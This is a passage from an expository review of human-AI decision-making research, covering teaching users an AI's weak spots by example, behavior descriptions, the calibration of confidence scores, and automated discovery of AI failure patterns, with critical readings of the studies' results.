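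Without training, the person gets five questions wrong. With α = 1, the lesson "use the AI" from the 1150 question can cover 1100 and 1200 but must stop before 1500, so it corrects three mistakes. The same lesson from the 1700 question also covers 1720, so it corrects two. Lessons from the 1500, 1550 and 1900 questions would correct nothing, because the person already answers those alone. The algorithm picks 1150 first (1100 or 1200 would work equally well) and then 1700, after which the person gets all eight questions right.

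If the lesson from 1150 extended past 1550, it would correct three mistakes and cause two new ones. The algorithm's choice of examples also depends on when the user relied on the AI before the lessons. For someone who always used it, the mistakes would be on 1500, 1550 and 1900, so the algorithm would teach those instead.

### What "near-optimal" means

Mozannar and colleagues prove that, when α = 1, the loss with the examples the algorithm chooses satisfies

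L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best) + (1/e) × L(none)

Here L(best) is the loss after teaching with the best set of the same number of examples, L(none) is the loss without teaching, and e is about 2.718. The algorithm therefore reduces the loss by at least 63% as much as the best set would. If a person would make 30 mistakes without teaching and 10 after seeing the best nine examples, they would make at most 17 after seeing the algorithm's nine.

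The proof relies on diminishing returns. Consistent lessons never conflict on the practice cases, so a new example can only correct mistakes, and it corrects fewer as earlier examples cover more cases. Greedy search is known to do well on such problems. Mozannar and colleagues also show that a more general version, finding the smallest set of examples that reaches a target loss, is NP-hard, so no known fast method always solves it.

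The guarantee applies only to the practice cases, and only if the learner adopts every lesson and radius exactly. It is also relative, because it measures the algorithm against the best set of consistent regions, which may not be very good. If the AI's errors are so irregular that every consistent region contains only one or two cases, even the best nine examples will teach little.

On small photographs, four examples chosen by a version of the selection method without the consistency condition raised a simulated learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. Eight random examples raised it to 95.3%, and 14 chosen by a standard method for finding typical cases raised it to 96.5%. Careful selection mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

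Other simulations tested what happens when the developer knows less about the learner. These learners were more accurate than the AI but used it too often, which left them 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. Thirty examples cut the gap to 6.4 points if the developer knew everything about the learner, and to 6.9 if the developer didn't know the learner's prior. But the gap was still 13.5 points if the developer didn't know which cases the learner was good at.

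### The HotpotQA experiment

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on 150 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 in each of three groups. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that readers answer by combining facts from Wikipedia passages. The researchers removed one relevant sentence from each passage to make the task harder. They had found only a few small patterns in the errors of a leading HotpotQA model, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics (such as plants, films or soccer) and always wrong on the rest.

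Workers in the taught group went through nine examples, each from a different topic. For each one, they

- answered the question or pressed a button to let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first
- saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and the recommended decision
- saw the ten most important words in the surrounding region and two contrasting examples, one just inside the region and one just outside it, where the opposite decision was correct
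- wrote a rule describing the region and what to do there

They then answered 15 test questions without feedback, with their own rules on the screen. The AI was right on seven of these and wrong on eight.

A second group studied 18 examples selected with LIME, a tool that highlights the words that most influence a model's output. These workers solved nine and only read the other nine. They saw no contrasting examples or descriptions of regions. The third group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding whether to use it.

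The scores in the table range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. The AI alone would have scored 46.7.

| | Overall score | Score on questions they answered | Score on questions left to the AI | Share left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 55% |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 45% |
| Untaught, saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 49% |
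| Taught, accurate rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 | 53% |
| Taught, inaccurate rules | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 59% |

Overall, the taught group did about as well as the untaught group. That comparison is hard to interpret because the untaught group gained an advantage unrelated to teaching from seeing the AI's answers. The researchers did not measure how well people did without any AI, so it is also unclear whether the AI helped any of the groups.

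The last two rows split the taught group by the rules people wrote. Without looking at the test scores, the researchers judged that 25 of the 50 correctly identified the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about something other than the topic, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. People who wrote accurate rules scored 9 points higher overall than the rest (p = 0.01).

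### Did the teaching work, or did better learners stand out?

The researchers randomized which of the three groups people joined, but not whether they wrote accurate rules. As with the CAJA players who described Marvin's errors well, careful readers may have done better at both writing the rules and answering the questions.

The scores fit this explanation quite well. Someone who knows the AI's strong topics should do best on the questions they leave to it, and would score 100 on those if they used that knowledge perfectly. People with accurate rules scored 53.4, not far above the 46.7 they would have got by pressing the button at random. Judging by these scores, they left to the AI about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that these people often didn't follow their own rules. Some may have pressed the button because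 they couldn't find the answer and had nothing to lose.

People with accurate rules gained most of their advantage on the questions they answered themselves, where they scored 73.9, against 60.6 for people without accurate rules. The AI's strong topics had been chosen at random, so knowing them would not obviously make the remaining questions easier. People with accurate rules were also faster, at about 32 seconds a question against 41, which suggests they were better readers rather than more diligent ones. In the LIME group, people with accurate rules also did better on the questions they answered themselves, but no better on those they left to the AI.

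The statistical evidence for the 9-point gap is also weaker than it looks. The published margins of error match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, but each person gave 15 answers. Good readers tend to do well on all their questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The comparison between the taught group and the LIME group is better evidence for the method because people were randomly assigned to these groups. In the LIME group, 14 of the 50 people wrote accurate rules, compared with 25 in the taught group (p = 0.02). The taught group also scored 5 points higher overall. Its members left more questions to the AI but earned almost as many points from their own answers, so they would have got most of those extra questions wrong. The method probably helped people learn the AI's topics and may have improved their decisions, but the experiment can't show that learning the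 topics caused any improvement in their decisions.

### Skill and similarity

Mozannar and colleagues assume that teaching changes when people use the AI but not how well they do the task themselves. This assumption is more plausible for experienced doctors than for crowd workers who have just answered nine practice questions with feedback.

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, found that examples can improve people's own skill. They gave short tutorials to people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, a task on which a simple model was 86% accurate. The tutorials consisted of written guidelines, ten examples with the model's most important words highlighted, or both. In the first experiment, 480 people then judged 20 reviews without help from the model. Accuracy after the tutorials was around 60%. People who had seen the guidelines or randomly chosen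 examples were significantly more accurate than those who had no tutorial.

Lai and colleagues tested two methods of selecting examples, and neither worked better than choosing them at random. But they selected the examples to illustrate the patterns the model used, not to show when to rely on it. The model happened to be right about all ten examples in each tutorial, so participants never saw it fail there. About 90% of those who got guidelines together with selected examples called the tutorial useful, but this group did no better than the others.

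The method also depends on predicting which cases will seem similar to the learner. In the HotpotQA experiment, the researchers estimated this from a language model's numerical representations of the passages, which grouped them by topic. Some workers saw other similarities. After an example about films, one wrote that the AI was bad at comparing release dates. That is a sensible guess from a single question, but it would lead the worker to distrust the AI on dates in music or politics and to trust it on other questions about films.

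The experiment did not use information about the workers' prior habits or skills, which had accounted for much of the effect in the simulations. It therefore tested the teaching format more than the idea of fitting examples to the learner.

### Other tests of teaching by example

People can learn a good deal from unselected examples if they get feedback on enough of them. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied an AI that answered questions about pictures. They hand-picked seven questions, such as "Is it raining?", and paired each with 100 randomly chosen images. Mozannar and colleagues mistakenly describe this as teaching with seven hand-picked examples. Each of the 280 workers saw only one question and predicted either whether the AI would answer it correctly or its exact answer, for 50 images with feedback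 and then 50 without.

Feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting whether the AI would answer correctly from 63% to about 76%. Always predicting success would have scored 58%. Their accuracy at predicting the AI's exact answer rose from 21% to 51%. For example, they learned that the AI usually answered "no" to the question about rain, whatever the picture showed. Explanations of the AI's answers brought no significant further improvement. A real user would face far more than one question, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test whether better predictions led to better decisions.

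*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a real model that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. People who had only general information about the AI were 77.2% accurate with its help. Those who also practised on selected examples with feedback reached 80.4%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26 after correction for multiple tests). A third group, which also read a written description of each region, reached 82.6%, a significant improvement over no practice (p = 0.04). With about 50 people in each group, the 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance, and those groups also learned about different regions.

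More recent results are discouraging, though they come from other kinds of training. *To Err Is AI!* reports a 2024 experiment in which people trained by debugging an AI using its explanations. The training did not improve the accuracy of their estimates of the AI's performance or their decisions about when to rely on it.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK different introductions to an AI that checks photographs of skin for melanoma. Some saw two confident predictions, some two unconfident ones, some one of each, and some none. Participants then rated their trust in 15 further predictions. Neither the examples nor experience over the 15 cases significantly affected how well participants' trust matched the AI's accuracy.

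This was a weak test of teaching by example. It used only two examples, participants never learned the correct diagnoses during the task, and Ventura and colleagues measured ratings of trust rather than decisions to rely on the AI. A fifth group also saw that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's prediction. This group's ratings of individual predictions differed from those of people who saw no examples, but not consistently across measures.

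Examples may be more useful when people don't have to remember them. In an experiment in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people saw two similar past cases while making each decision, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each case. This reduced overreliance, and people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone.

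## Does it help to show users the AI's weak spots or its confidence while they work?

People forget what they learned in training or apply it to the wrong cases, so a developer may prefer to show them the relevant fact when they make a decision. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes doing this with *behavior descriptions*, short statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of input. For example, a description might warn that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time, or that a program that writes picture captions often mistakes mountain climbing for skiing.

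Cabrera and colleagues give three principles for writing descriptions of an AI's weak spots. A description should be *actionable*, helping the user decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. It should be *simple*, because people learn simple error boundaries more easily. It should also be *significant*, covering only failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

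Fixing a known failure would be better than describing it to users, but developers often can't fix it quickly. New training data may be expensive or hard to find, and fixing one problem can cause others.

### An experiment with reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues tested behavior descriptions on 225 Mechanical Turk workers, who each labelled 30 items in one of three tasks. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers and a description whenever an item came from one of the AI's two weak groups. Typical descriptions were that the model was 20% accurate on this type of item, or that it confused two particular classes 80% of the time.

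The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, 2 of the 5 in the first weak group and 1 of the 5 in the second. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, although they had told participants it was 90%.

| Task | First weak group | Second weak group | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hotel review genuine or fake? | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (p < 0.001) |
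| Which of ten scenes is in a satellite image? | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Which of ten species is a bird? | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | About 8 points higher (p = 0.048) |

The gains in the last column are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. People working alone got about 56% of the reviews right, so those with descriptions reached about 70%, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate. The bird task was the only one where people with descriptions did better than both the AI and people working alone.

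These results come from a comparison with people who had no AI at all, so some or all of the gain could have come from the AI's answers rather than the descriptions. Adding descriptions to the AI's answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

### Correcting failures and relying more elsewhere

A description can help in two ways. The more obvious is that users correct the failures it warns about, and the woodpecker task is the clearest example. People working alone could tell the two species apart quite well. Those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did significantly worse, apparently because they trusted it. Those who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than the answers-only group, so the descriptions mostly undid harm the AI had caused.

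Descriptions of the AI's weak spots can also help by leading users to rely more on the AI for items without a warning. On ordinary reviews, people using the AI without descriptions were about 13 points more accurate than people working alone, and people who also had descriptions were about 20 points more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable once users know its errors fall into a few groups. They call this the more consistent of the two effects, but the 7-point difference between having descriptions and not having them wasn't significant, and on satellite images it was only about 1 point.

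Knowing that an answer is probably wrong helps only people who can supply a better one. Participants could correct the AI's answers about woodpeckers. They could also correct its answers about satellite images, but they noticed those mistakes without any warning. With reviews, they did little better than chance on their own, and descriptions of the AI's weak spots didn't significantly improve their performance on either group of reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues think these participants didn't know whether to override the AI.

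The review descriptions contained enough information to act on. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it on every review with a warning would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants may have distrusted the figures or not thought to use them this way. A description that recommended the opposite answer might have worked better.

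Correcting known failures would probably help less in ordinary use than it did in this experiment. A third of the items came from weak groups. If the AI had really been 90% accurate overall, with its accuracy inside and outside those groups unchanged, only about 8% of items would have come from them. The false 90% figure may also have made the descriptions look more useful, because people who didn't see them had no warning that the figure was too high.

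The descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. People who saw the descriptions became more accurate during the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per item in the review task and 0.3 in the bird task. This suggests that people needed practice to use the descriptions well, although Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis.

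### Could a confidence score replace the mental model?

A statement like "The model is 20% accurate for this type of item" is similar to a confidence score, but it describes a group of items rather than a single answer. If an AI could attach an accurate probability to every answer, users might not need to learn where it fails. The score could even reflect information that users can't see, such as the test results that the hospital classifier had but the doctor didn't.

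To help users, confidence scores must be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. They must also *discriminate*, which means that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

Suppose Marvin, the AI in the CAJA game, is right about 80 objects in 100 and shows a score with each answer. With the game's payoffs of +4 and −16 cents, accepting pays only when an answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. Here are three ways Marvin's scores could turn out:

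| Scores shown | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC | Earnings if the player believes the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 100 objects | 80 | 0 | 0.5 | $0 |
| 95% on 80 objects, 20% on the other 20 | 76 and 4 | 0 | 0.875 | $2.40 |
| 99% on 80 objects, 90% on the other 20 | 76 and 4 | 0.172 | 0.875 | $0 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by their score and compute

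ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number, and confₘ and accₘ are the group's average confidence and its accuracy. In the last row, this is 0.8 × |0.99 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.90 − 0.20| = 0.172. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

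The scores in the first row are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to accept. Those in the last row are badly calibrated, but a player who has learned that "90%" usually means "wrong" can still earn $2.40. That player has a mental model of the scores instead of the objects. A model of the scores is probably easier to learn because it involves one number instead of several features, but the player still has to learn it from experience.

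### How good are language models' confidence scores?

Language models' confidence scores are often poorly calibrated but still somewhat informative to users. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%).

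| Estimated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

A mathematician who took these estimates literally would expect about 54 solutions, but there were only nine. Using the estimates only to decide which problems to try first would still beat chance, since the AUC was 0.714. That figure is imprecise because there were so few successes, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.91. The estimates were also made before the model attempted each problem, and forecasting success may be harder than judging a finished answer.

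Confidence in finished answers can be misleading too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence was hard to find. Answers with confidence scores of 90 to 100 were right far less often than those scores implied. Of the 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had scores above 80, though that alone wouldn't prove bad calibration, because a model that is nearly always right should also be confident about most of its few mistakes.

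Models also differ widely in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence.

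The worst-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 0.367, although it was newer than several models that did better. It is a small model, and larger models in the study usually scored better. Still, a user who has learned what "90%" confidence means for one model can't assume it means the same for the next.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores would be of limited help if they still could not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUCs, which measure this separation, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, a model can cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by withholding more than half of its right answers. A user who relied on such scores to avoid errors would have to redo a lot of good work.

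### What people do with confidence scores

Even good confidence scores may not improve people's decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 Mechanical Turk workers predict from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After making their own prediction, participants could switch to a model's prediction. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

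These scores were well calibrated. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point confidence band between 50% and 100%, so a calibrated model should have been right about 75% of the time, and this one was. Participants who saw the scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no scores switched about equally often at every confidence level.

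But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final predictions. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time. They were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, including the lowest, so they would have done best by always following it. A participant who doubted the model had only their own, usually worse, prediction to use instead, whereas a CAJA player can compute the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores might help more when people know things the model doesn't.

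People who use language models usually see a fluent explanation but no confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in answers from three older models with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations did worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

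The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were better calibrated and discriminated better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so, like Zhang's participants, they had no better answers to offer than the model's.

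Showing uncertainty scores doesn't always make people more accurate, even when they can check the AI's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Those who saw no uncertainty scores were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for those shown one score for the whole answer, 64.6% for those shown one per reasoning step, and 64.8% for those shown one per word. None of the differences was significant.

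Some of the confidence scores changed people's behaviour. People who saw scores for each word agreed with the AI 73% of the time, against 67% without scores. Those who saw scores for each step followed links on 32% of questions, against 56% without scores, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores in place of outside checks, which would be reasonable only if the scores were reliable. They also acknowledge that language models often remain overconfident when wrong. Because they did not choose answers with especially good scores, the experiment tests typical scores and can't show how people would use excellent ones.

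*The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment on whether users need help deciding what to do when an AI is uncertain. Compared with showing only the AI's recommendations, showing its uncertainty as well improved neither team performance nor users' mental models. When the researchers also taught participants what people and the AI were each good at, participants were significantly better at relying on themselves when they were right to do so, but team performance improved only somewhat.

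This teaching covered the user's own chance of being right, which a confidence score leaves out. A score of 60% is a good reason to override the AI if the user would be right 80% of the time, but not if the user would be right only half the time. But participants received the teaching together with the uncertainty display, so the result doesn't show whether the teaching would have worked as well on its own.

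## Can failure patterns be found automatically and taught as rules?

Cabrera and colleagues scripted their AI's weak spots, so they could describe them exactly. With a real model, someone has to find the weak spots and then describe them in words that users can apply to new cases. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues automated both steps with a method called IntegrAI and taught the resulting rules to users. The lessons helped people working with an image detector but not those working with a language model. Stringham and colleagues later tried to find out why.

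### How IntegrAI writes a rule

IntegrAI starts from a record of how people behave without training. For the traffic-light task described earlier, 25 people worked alone and then with the AI. For 400 images, this recorded both their own answers and their decisions to use the AI. The researchers then trained a program on these records to predict what people would do with the remaining images.

The method converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then looks for a *region*, a neighbourhood of similar cases in which people would do better to change their habits:

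gain = mistakes people make by habit − mistakes they would make by following the rule

Each region's rule is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". If people usually ignore the AI on 50 night-time images and get 18 wrong, while the AI gets 10 wrong, the rule "use the AI" has a gain of 8. A region can't be too small or too large, and its rule must be right for most of its cases. After finding one region, the method searches for another whose rule corrects the remaining mistakes, much like the earlier method for choosing teaching examples.

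A language model then uses image captions to write a sentence that distinguishes 15 images inside the region from 5 outside it. The method tests the sentence by looking for two counterexamples: the outside image that fits it best and the inside image that fits it worst. Their captions are added to the lists, and the model writes a new sentence.

In one example, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and various kinds of weather but not the absence of cars, because captions list only what a picture contains. The search then found a city street at night with many cars, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

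Tests without users suggest that both steps are imprecise. Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AIs with known strengths and weaknesses and checked whether IntegrAI recovered the right regions. Its adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road images. None of the three rival methods scored above 0.11 on any of them. In a separate test of the descriptions, the rounds of counterexamples changed the scores by less than the margin of error.

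The researchers taught users the rules in one lesson per region. In each, the user judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the region's description, the recommended action, the accuracy of people and the AI in that region, and a gallery of similar cases. Afterwards, users repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

### A gain with images and none with exam questions

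The exam questions came from 14 subjects in MMLU, and the AI was GPT-3.5-turbo, which explained each answer in a sentence. In both tasks, some people also saw IntegrAI's recommendation beside each test item.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
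| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The 5.4-point gain on traffic lights was significant. On exam questions, lessons made no significant difference, though the margins of error range from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy on exam questions by 5 points, but this could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.10).

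The content of the rules makes the gain harder to explain, because people improved after lessons with vague rules but not after lessons with clear ones. One rule for the road images covered city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs, so it would fit almost any photograph in the set. Several others were nearly as broad and overlapped with it. The rules for the exam questions were much clearer, and most named a subject such as marketing, psychology or anatomy.

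The wording of the rules therefore probably didn't cause the improvement with traffic lights. People may have learned more from the feedback or the galleries. They may also simply have become more willing to use the AI, since they pressed the button to take its answer on 25.5% of images after lessons and on 16.5% without them.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on exam questions. The AI was 20 points more accurate than the people, which left them little to contribute. GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations also sometimes contained signs of uncertainty, such as a statement that the question didn't specify which president, so users could tell that the answer was doubtful without a rule.

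### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues divided the process into stages and looked for the one that had failed. Their first possibility was that the language model had no failure patterns worth teaching. To test this, they defined two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

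Suppose an AI answers 200 school maths questions and gets 40 wrong.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 90 | 30 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Adding fractions | 18 | 12 | 30% | 0.67 |
| Adding negative fractions | 1 | 3 | 7.5% | 3 |

A warning about word problems would cover most of the errors, but users who followed it would give up 90 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. A warning about negative fractions would be very reliable but would rarely apply. A warning about the middle group would be a compromise between the two.

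Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. They note that the threshold should depend on the stakes. Under CAJA's payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if accuracy reaches 80%, which corresponds to an error ratio of 0.25, so all three groups would be worth avoiding. If right and wrong answers mattered equally, the threshold would be 1, and only negative fractions would qualify.

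The researchers applied the 0.5 threshold to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 problems labelled with 49 skills taught up to the eighth grade. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills met the threshold and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2%. The researchers left out a skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the comparison, although a skill the model always fails would be the easiest to teach users about. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo's error ratio was above 0.5 in every maths subject, so a user could simply have learned not to trust it with maths.

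Teachable patterns therefore existed. Mozannar and colleagues had ensured this in their own experiment by choosing five subjects in which GPT-3.5-turbo was unusually strong and five in which it was unusually weak. But a short lesson may achieve little. Someone who perfectly learned GPT-4o's one pattern would still have no warning of almost 89% of its errors.

### Can a program recover patterns that are already known?

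The next possibility was that the patterns existed but IntegrAI described them badly. Stringham and colleagues compared four methods on groups they had already identified:

- *Direct* gives GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- *D5* also shows it questions the model got right, and asks how the two sets differ.
- *IntegrAI* works as described above, but looks only for the AI's errors.
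- *Mapper Graphs* links overlapping clusters of similar questions and merges those with many errors.

Another language model rated how well the closest description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The numbers in brackets show how many patterns there were to find.

| | GPT-4o, school maths (1) | GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths (5) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths (5) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health (2) |
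|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper Graphs | none | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

Descriptions that scored 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important. For abstract algebra, Direct's description mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups and scored 4. IntegrAI's described complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning and scored 3, though a user would learn very little from it.

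These scores measure only whether a method found the known patterns. They don't penalise false ones, which could be a particular problem for Direct because it never sees the right answers. For example, if most questions in a test involve money, most wrong answers will too, even if the model handles money well. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring that the model does badly on each weakness listed, that the list covers its weaknesses as fully as possible, and that each description is neither too broad nor too narrow. To check all three, they invent test results for a hypothetical model with known weaknesses.

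Stringham and colleagues conclude that noisy descriptions may have contributed to the lack of improvement on exam questions. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because most of the rules taught in that experiment named their subjects clearly. People also appeared to learn from the same rules in Stringham and colleagues' own user study.

### Twenty people before and after the lessons

In that study, 20 people saw 20 multiple-choice questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the rules and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people gave more correct judgements the second time (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, and those with it gained 11.

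The results varied greatly by subject:

| | Correct before lessons | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that no rule covered | 0% | 63% |

People mostly improved on subjects that the rules mentioned and got worse on subjects that only resembled them, so even an accurate rule can mislead people who can't tell which subjects it covers. One rule recommended the AI for sociology, for example, and participants seem to have applied it to moral scenarios, where the AI was weak. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lessons and 3 times after. They also seem to have applied a warning about quantitative questions to statistics and machine learning.

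The study has several weaknesses. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after many crowd workers gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Acquaintances may try harder than ordinary users, and may guess what result the researchers hope for. Participants also saw the same questions twice, and the study had no untaught group to show how much they would have improved just by thinking again. But rethinking wouldn't easily explain why they became so much worse on moral scenarios, so the rules almost certainly changed people's judgements, for better and for worse.

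The size of the gain is also in doubt because the researchers added five questions that no rule covered. People got credit on these for recognising that none of the rules applied, which they could hardly have done before learning the rules. If these questions made up a quarter of the 20, as the design suggests, improving from 0% to 63% on them would by itself raise the average score by about 16 points, which would be most or all of the overall gain.

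### Team accuracy or predicted failures?

Mozannar and colleagues judged the lessons by the accuracy of people and AI together, while Stringham and colleagues argue for measuring whether users can tell when the AI is likely to fail. The same lesson can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an AI gets 50% of statistics questions right and a user gets 40%. If the user learns that the AI is weak at statistics and starts answering alone, team accuracy on those questions falls by 10 points. If the user instead asks a colleague who is right 90% of the time, it rises by 40 points.

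People in the MMLU experiment had no colleague to ask and were right only 53% of the time on their own, so team accuracy was a poor test of what they had learned. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can often look it up, pay an expert or put off the decision.

The argument for measuring team accuracy is that users need better results, and better predictions of AI failures don't guarantee them. People may predict failures well when a researcher asks, but not think about them while working. In the earlier HotpotQA experiment, even people who had written accurate rules often didn't follow them. A measure based on prediction would also miss the harm when a lesson leads people to reject correct AI answers that they can't work out themselves.

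The question Stringham and colleagues asked also measured more than prediction, because people who already know the answer might say they would not use the AI even if they expect it to be right. A better experiment would ask directly whether the AI will succeed, and then let the same people answer alone, accept the AI's answer or pay for a reliable one, as participants could in the speech-translation study. If lessons improved predictions but not earnings in that experiment, the problem would be how people use what they know.

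### Failure patterns in newer models

Several methods from 2026 look for patterns in more recent models. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a decision tree whose branches are plain-language descriptions of questions. At each branch, a language model proposes several ways to divide the questions without seeing how any AI answered them. TIDE then keeps the division that makes each AI's results most consistent within groups and the differences between AIs largest.

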